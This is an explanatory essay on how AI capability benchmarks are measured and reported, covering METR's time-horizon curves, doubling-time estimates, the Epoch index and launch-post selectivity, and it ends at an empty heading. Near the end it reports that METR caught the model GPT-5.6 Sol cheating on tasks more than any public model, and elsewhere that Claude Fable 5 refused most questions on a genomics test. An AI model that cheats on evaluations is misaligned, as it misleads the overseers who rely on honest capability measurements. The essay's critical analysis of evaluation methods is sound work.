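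A risk assessor asking whether a model could help someone break into a computer network should look at pass@k with a large budget, because an attacker may be able to try many times and a successful break-in is easy to recognise. pass^k matters more if a single failed attempt would raise the alarm. It also matters for accidents, but neither measure captures how bad a failure is. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card, and a benchmark may give that the same zero as an agent that gives up.

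The Princeton group has since tried to measure these things separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from a part of τ-bench without known grading errors.

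Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. But on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse. That limits how far a buyer can rely on an agent to ask for help when it needs it.

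Only a ninth of the overall score depends on whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. An agent that solves every task by a different route each time loses points, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer. The researchers also measured consistency of outcome on its own and, after correcting an error in an earlier version of the calculation, found it low in all the models. On this measure, an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets full marks, just like one that succeeds five times. This may partly explain why smaller models often looked as consistent as larger ones or more so, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

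McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more reliable on every benchmark they analysed except HealthBench. This and the Princeton finding can both be true because the two studies measured reliability differently. McFadyen and colleagues defined it as the share of runs that succeed, on tasks the model had solved at least twice. An agent that goes from solving a task half the time to three quarters of the time becomes more reliable by both measures. But the Princeton measure falls when an agent that always failed a task begins to solve it half the time. A buyer replacing an old agent with a new one may well see more successes along with more unpredictable failures.

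Neither study comes close to the standard that unattended work may require. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

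## Turning scores into a trend line

METR estimates a model's 50% and 80% horizons by fitting a curve to the model's passes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It then fits a straight line through the horizons of successive models, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that this slope mattered more than the exact horizon of any one model. Later analyses mostly support him on the long-run slope and show how much a single model's horizon can change.

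### One model's curve

The curve gives the probability P that a model completes a task that takes a skilled person t minutes:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios matter, so going from a 10-minute task to a 20-minute one reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from five hours to ten.

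GPT-5's original figures are enough to draw its whole curve. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so β(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. The two logarithms differ by 2.45, the number of times 25 minutes must double to reach 137. Dividing 1.39 by 2.45 gives a β of about 0.56.

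With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. The curve predicts 78% success on half-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. A horizon of about two hours is therefore compatible with many failures on much shorter tasks and some successes on much longer ones. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which turns the same slope into 0.81 and leaves the horizons unchanged.)

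METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. It fits each model separately and weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, according to a March 2026 analysis for METR by the statistician Alexander Barry. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four standalone tasks.

METR calculates the confidence intervals by bootstrapping. Its software draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

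Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than this, because both were tested on the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### From horizons to a doubling time

For the trend, METR uses only models that had a longer horizon than every earlier model when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fits a straight line by least squares. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

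| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 suite, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth, so differences that look small in months become large over a year or two.

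An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a tenfold error would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about two years. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. At the faster rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the same error would change the date by only one year.

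In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the first fit does not force later models to have longer horizons, let alone horizons that grow at a steady rate. Some critics have suspected that the exponential trend follows from the choice of curve. Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's method in other ways but do not dispute the exponential growth.

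Other curves give similar results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It compares METR's curve with one on which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

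Different success curves can give different success rates for the same model on tasks of a given length. If GPT-5 had a constant chance of failure per minute and the same 50% horizon, it would pass 86% of half-hour tasks and 9% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 25.

### Three revisions in one year

METR's January 2026 suite changed the horizons of old and new models in opposite directions:

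| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the line steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR describes the first change as 20% faster progress, which is the drop in doubling time. The number of doublings per year rose by about 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but only because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

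The models had not changed, and METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it added them without a rigid rule for what belonged in the suite. The new doubling time was still inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

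The choice of benchmark can matter even more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was under three months. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easier problems, which would make weak models look weaker than they are and so exaggerate later growth.

The larger suite made individual horizon estimates more precise. Opus 4.5's upper limit fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

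In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had applied regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values, and this made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve starts high for short tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% only at a longer task length. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. For weak models, the penalty had made the 50% horizons too short, and it had also lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all of them.

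By then METR's task suite was close to saturation. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends entirely on how the curve continues beyond METR's data.

METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours reflects the same problem. No task in the suite takes longer than about 30 hours, which is less than one doubling beyond 16. A model with a 16-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would still pass about 37% of 30-hour tasks. A reliable estimate needs plenty of tasks that the model mostly fails, and the suite has hardly any for a model this strong. METR stopped adding points to the original plot after Claude Mythos in May 2026.

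Kinniment and colleagues resumed the measurements in November with new, harder tasks. They found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and they estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about sevenfold a year, rather than the tenfold implied by the 3.6-month estimate. This rough check uses only two points from different task suites, so it doesn't refute the fitted figure.

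Many versions of the doubling time are in circulation, so readers need to know the task suite and starting date to interpret any one figure. Newsroom America, for example, reported that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and "about four" fits the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023.

### One model, many horizons

Barry used Opus 4.6 to test how much the analysis affects the result, because it was the model closest to the suite's limit. The logistic curve rises to almost 100% on very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. The only way to make these failures less improbable under the fit is to flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

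He demonstrated the effect by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

This test result is awkward for a measure of ability, because a model that makes fewer careless mistakes should not score lower. Kwa describes a related fault in the 80% horizon. It is calculated from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. He would prefer a more flexible curve but thought the suite had too few tasks to support one.

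| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's curve after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Most of these alternatives are at least as reasonable as METR's choice. When Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted its results, the common slope did best. All of the alternatives lower the horizon, so the published estimate of 12 hours was probably on the high side, but they all stay inside the published interval, the last one only just.

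Opus 4.6's drop on private tasks comes mainly from four research problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 passed at most half of its attempts at each, while Opus 4.6 passed at least 86%. Contamination is a possible explanation, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The four problems all involve optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is generally strong. Barry concludes that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. He found much smaller differences for the other models, usually 5% to 10%.

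shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had made a similar complaint about the original suite. It had only six tasks in the range of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed them all. shash42 suspected that this was because Anthropic was then cautious about teaching its models to hack. A company could raise its horizon by training on such contests, since METR had published descriptions of the tasks.

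This is a good argument against reading much into one company's lead, but a weaker one against the trend, which is based on many models from several companies. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a commenter replied that many different curves fit the data reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon, and statisticians have not agreed on how to define it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) describes two definitions. The first is the task length at which a model would pass a task of average difficulty for that length 80% of the time. The second uses a random task of that length instead, which is closer to what a user faces.

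Suppose a model has success rates of 98%, 80% and 20% on three one-hour tasks. Its average is only 66%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour if it is defined by the success rate on the middle task, but shorter if it is defined by the average.

Moss found that the two definitions gave horizons roughly ten times apart. For the latest model in his data, apparently Opus 4.5, his 80% horizons were about 110 minutes and five minutes, while METR's was 42 minutes. He concluded that METR's figures were far too long for practical purposes.

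METR's statisticians replied that their curve already includes the variation between tasks, because they fit it to all attempts at tasks of each length. Barry had also built a model using the second definition, and his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's horizons were shorter because Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, and so overstates the variation between tasks. This is plausible, and Moss accepted that it could be the reason. But two careful analyses of almost the same data gave results on opposite sides of METR's figure, so an 80% horizon is best treated as a rough estimate.

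### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but they treat each task's human time as exact. To estimate the effect of errors in these times, Barry added more error by multiplying the times by random factors, then refitted the curves and tracked how the horizons changed as the errors grew. He extended this pattern backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. By this method, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be 25% to 40% shorter, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 would hardly change.

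The uncertainty is large because nobody can observe the data with less error than it already has. When Barry doubled the error, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. As a simpler check, he counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours. This shortened recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some were still above eight hours. A few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths therefore can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

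ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the errors in human times through both fits. The analysis, published on 29 November, allows for tasks with few human attempts, tasks with only an estimated time, and attempts that failed. It found that:

- the confidence intervals of the horizons widen by 14%;
- counting failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%;
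- a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction;
- the doubling time moves by less than 10% in every version.

If all the testers were unusually slow or fast, a 27-hour horizon could therefore be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor equals a little over four months of progress. The correction for failed attempts is about as large as Barry's correction for noise but goes in the opposite direction.

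The doubling time is robust as long as the error is similar for short and long tasks. The error could differ if, as ErnestScribbler suggests, METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and growth would look too slow. METR has not published the data needed to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

An error in human times that grows with task length has little effect on the long-run trend. METR's human times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the times were right at the short end and twice too long at the long end, one of those doublings would be false, and the doubling time would be off by about 8%. But the rise from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour one is only four doublings. If the same error fell within that range, one of the four would be false, and the true doubling time would be a third longer than the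 measured one.

This is why Kwa is confident about the trend since 2019 but passes on his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning about recent years. METR has only estimates for most of its long tasks, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured speedup in 2025. Testing only a general error, as with the factor of 2.3, would not reveal this.

### What one doubling is worth

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They allowed the amount to vary by modeling the relationship between human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They used the same spline for every model, which gave them enough data to estimate its shape.

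Over most of the range, the suite's tasks got harder for models fairly steadily as the time humans needed increased, but average difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model that becomes just good enough for tasks at this level of difficulty can therefore go from a horizon of a few minutes to one of half an hour with very little improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes much more improvement.

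The bending curves predicted results on held-out task families better than straight ones on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same, so the correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era.

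This finding still affects the trend, because METR's fit for models since 2023 starts with GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes. Part of the growth since then was therefore in a range where doublings were easier to achieve. The finding does not invalidate the later growth from half an hour to many hours, but it is a reason not to compare the speed of progress in 2024 directly with that in 2026.

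Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than METR's original curve implies. If attempts were independent, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all have had the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time. Running a model eight times on one task is therefore a poor substitute for running it on several different tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI an ability score without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's plot may therefore work better as a measure of general ability on the suite than as a literal measure of hours. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer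 than a day.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses a similar ability score and does not convert it into time. Its basis is item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built on this principle. A model of ability θ should answer a question correctly with probability

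1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. This is METR's curve with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. The fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so that they agree as well as possible with the known results.

Models tested on more than one benchmark connect the benchmarks' scales. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. Model X scores 50% on the easier one, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y scores 88% on the easier benchmark, which puts it two units above X, and 50% on the harder one. The harder benchmark is therefore two units more difficult. If model Z is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 88%, it is two units above Y and four above X, although X and Z were not tested on the same benchmark.

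The index's units have no natural meaning. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and no number of points corresponds to an hour of work. But the index can use benchmarks for which nobody has measured how long people take, and it can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones.

It also avoids a problem with percentages. Take the same three models and add a third benchmark that is two units harder again:

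| Benchmark | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Medium | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 2% | 12% | 50% |

In this example, each model is set to be better than the last by the same amount. Yet progress seems to slow down on the easy benchmark, where scores rise by 38 points and then 10, and to speed up on the hard one, where they rise by 10 points and then 38. A percentage score on its own can't show acceleration, because the size of each gain depends on how close the models are to the top or bottom of the scale.

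Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that indexes do not really solve this. He accepts that benchmark scores can usually rank models, but not that they can measure how much better one model is than another. He compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because the test's designers scaled it that way. He thinks METR's horizon is little more than an exponential function of the total score on its tasks.

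The close match that Nguyen and Fithian found between horizons and ability scores supports this last point. However, human time gives the scale a meaning outside the benchmark, which the Epoch index lacks. Researchers can also check where that meaning becomes unreliable, as the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows, but no comparable check exists for a point on the index.

After METR's plot stopped in May 2026, some commentators estimated newer models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) quotes one such estimate, which puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September. He objects that this is far above what companies report from their own work. It also looks too high by METR's standards, because in November METR measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on public models, and 80% horizons have usually been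 several times shorter. Converting index scores to horizons assumes that the old relationship between the two scales continues beyond the range where anyone had measured both.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI examined this question in April 2026 with four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch compared eight possible shapes of progress, including a straight line, two separate lines, and curves that keep getting steeper.

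A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers compared curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the results of models released over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, and frequent releases can look like faster progress.

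Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best across the measures, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. They started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily steepening curves also predicted well, so the researchers could not give a precise growth rate.

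WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models before the change, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

The three measures that did accelerate are not independent evidence. All of them concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can use the same kind of checking to train their models. Lewis argues that the acceleration in METR's horizons and the Epoch index may have a common cause in how people build benchmarks, so one does not confirm the other. Epoch says that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. Faster progress on programming and mathematics benchmarks is well supported, but these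 measures can't establish that progress has sped up in everything.

It is also unclear whether growth is still speeding up or has settled at a new, faster rate. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data up to GPT-5.2, including steady exponential growth and two curves that could accelerate, and all four fit equally well. If growth was exponential, the doubling time was about 4.3 months. The steady and accelerating curves reach a one-month horizon less than a year apart, but they diverge further after that.

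Evidence from November 2026 suggests that progress sped up again, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025.

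Even the low end of that range would be a real acceleration over a period that already included reasoning models. But outsiders can check only part of the case. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

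## Who publishes the scores and what they leave out

A benchmark score usually becomes public in one of four ways. The model's developer puts it in a launch post or a system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks), the benchmark's maker adds it to a leaderboard, an outside tester reruns the benchmark, or researchers publish it in a paper. They differ in who makes the choices behind the number:

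| Where the score appears | Who picks the benchmark | Who picks the scaffold | Who picks the models to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post or system card | The developer | The developer, at least for its own model | The developer |
| Maker's leaderboard | The maker | The maker, or a team submitting an entry | The maker and any teams that submit |
| Independent rerun | The tester | The tester | The tester, among models it can access |
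| Research paper | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers, within their budget |

### What a launch post shows

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post of 9 July, has 39 rows of scores, but the text above them mostly describes wins. On coding, it names three tests on which the top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, set a record. SWE-Bench Pro appears only in the tables, where Sol scored 64.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80%. OpenAI had a defensible reason to leave this result out of the text, since it published its audit of Pro's faulty problems the same month. But the text also omits Sol's loss to a Claude model on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, which the tables show as 83% to 87.8%.

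The text can also be unclear about how a model was run. It gives Sol's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, as 92.2%. According to the tables, that score came from a setting called Ultra, in which four agents work in parallel. In its ordinary setting, Sol scored 90.4%, still ahead of the best listed rival's 88%.

On all five tests of AI self-improvement, OpenAI compared Sol only with its own models. It explains some of the other gaps. For instance, it left Fable 5 out of a genomics test because the model refused most of the questions. For ARC-AGI-3 it used a result for Claude Opus 4.8 at less than maximum effort, because nobody had published any other.

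Comparing scores from one launch to the next is even harder. Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead. The Next Web (2026) lists scores on that version of 57.9% for Astra and 37.3% for its predecessor. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's July score would make the new model look much worse.

OpenAI's figures for Sol on two hacking benchmarks also changed between the launches. Sol's ExploitBench score rose from 73.5% to 78.5%, and its ExploitGym score fell from 33.7% to 30.3%. The time limit alone can make this much difference. In July, Sol scored 24.9% on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 33.7% with six. OpenAI ran Astra on both benchmarks without its product's safeguards. That is the right way to judge how dangerous a model could be, but most customers can't use the model without those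 safeguards.

System cards can include more detail, but that also leaves more room for mistakes. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after releasing it. Figures in three sections had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The card had also listed maximum, rather than high, as the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Anthropic listed the changes at the front of the document, which is good practice, but copies of those figures made before the correction still have the wrong model's name on them.

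### The benchmarks that companies highlight

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied how companies choose benchmarks. They read the main announcement for each of the 139 models that 11 prominent builders, four of them Chinese, released in 2025. They recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks mentioned, then sorted them by what the benchmarks' makers claim they measure, because the companies' own labels were inconsistent. For example, LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

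Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%. SWE-bench Verified, in seventh place, was the only clear agent benchmark among the top 15.

During the year, companies highlighted benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often and benchmarks of agents' abilities more often. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the sample date from 2025, as do seven of the 13 that test how well a model coordinates its tools. Some of these dates may be wrong, since Baack and colleagues also date SWE-bench Verified to 2025, although OpenAI released it in August 2024. Even so, of the 15 most popular benchmarks in the sample, only GPQA Diamond,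 a set of graduate-level science questions, is still in OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.6.

Companies also increasingly highlight benchmarks they helped to make. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a model builder had fully or partly created and then used to test its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Criticism seemed to make little difference to a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the report.

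Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. Their data clearly show that launch posts are a poor basis for comparing models, but the companies' motive is harder to establish. Some models in the sample generate images, audio or video, and these need different tests from a programming model. Companies also have good reason to drop a saturated benchmark. The study covers only announcements, so it leaves out the additional tests in system cards, including nearly all the safety tests.

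Choosing which scores to publish can mislead readers even if every score is correct. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 40 benchmarks, and chance decides which model scores higher on each. The company can expect its model to win on about 20, which is enough to fill a launch post and leave out the losses.

### Leaderboards, reruns and papers

A benchmark's maker can't choose a different test for each model, but may depend on companies for early access. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made training data, tested Fable 5 before its release. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the model 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, on a software engineering benchmark. Opus 4.8 came second with 45.3%, and the next three models scored between 40.8% and 41.5%. Fable 5 clearly leads, but the order of the other four is uncertain.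 Mercor also used different effort settings for Opus 4.8 (high) and the older Opus 4.7 (maximum).

Two publishers can get different scores from the same model and benchmark without either making an obvious mistake. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google's cloud servers and got scores that did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic traced the mismatch to how strictly each system enforced the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends for each task. A system that treats the recommended memory as a hard limit can shut down a program that briefly needs more, while a more lenient system lets the program finish.

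Companies' scores on the same test may not be comparable if they use different scoring rules. OpenAI warns in a footnote to its GPT-5.6 post that its scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards.

Independent tests often confirm companies' own scores. When Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on a selection of top models, none of the companies' published scores differed significantly from its own. This is evidence against widespread inflation, at least on that test. But the test setup can affect scores less on a set of questions like GPQA than on an agent benchmark. In another Epoch analysis, covered by The Decoder, one model's GPQA score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings, while changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points.

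An independent tester can put every model through the same set-up, though that set-up may differ from other testers'. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 80% of those 484 could score anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6% on the full set. Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date may differ for that reason alone. Epoch publishes the code that defines its tests, and it notes that many testers don't even report the prompt they used.

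Independent testers can also have trouble reaching the model they want to test. Anthropic's safeguards screened prompts to Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the system refused some of the testers' prompts and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, which some testers used as their scaffold, the switch happened automatically and appeared only in a separate log entry. A published score for Fable 5 could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so some testers withheld their private questions.

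Research papers usually explain their methods best. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, documented its costs and discarded runs. But major AI conferences take five to six months to publish a submission, according to Baack and colleagues, and by then companies have often replaced the models. Papers can also be poorly documented. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviewed about 110 publications and found that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's data, when and how. The review deliberately collected work critical of benchmarks, so it is less useful for judging how common such problems are.

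### How independent is METR?

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its co-founder Beth Barnes had earlier written on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding.

The companies do give METR free access to models and free tokens. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, describes the computing credits as given in return for METR's help testing the companies' models. METR also uses the credits for its own research and engineering, and Barnes listed free access among METR's "conflicting incentives". Only the developer can give METR access to an unreleased model.

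When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release, OpenAI supplied three things an outsider would not have had: a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report.

METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI did allow some unflattering findings, including that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. That is a good sign about this review, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would allow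 a finding that threatened a launch.

The cheating left METR without a usable time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A less careful publisher could have published only one of them and described it accurately. OpenAI's launch tables, published 13 days later, include no time horizon, which seems right given METR's warning.

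METR's public list of time horizons has gaps for other reasons too. METR tells readers not to treat the list as "a complete record of the most capable models". METR has limited staff and prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. In May 2026 the list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. This rule is sensible, but it makes very capable models more likely to be missing, because they are more likely to exceed the range of the tasks or find ways around them. A gap at the top of the chart is therefore not evidence that progress has paused.

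### OpenAI and FrontierMath

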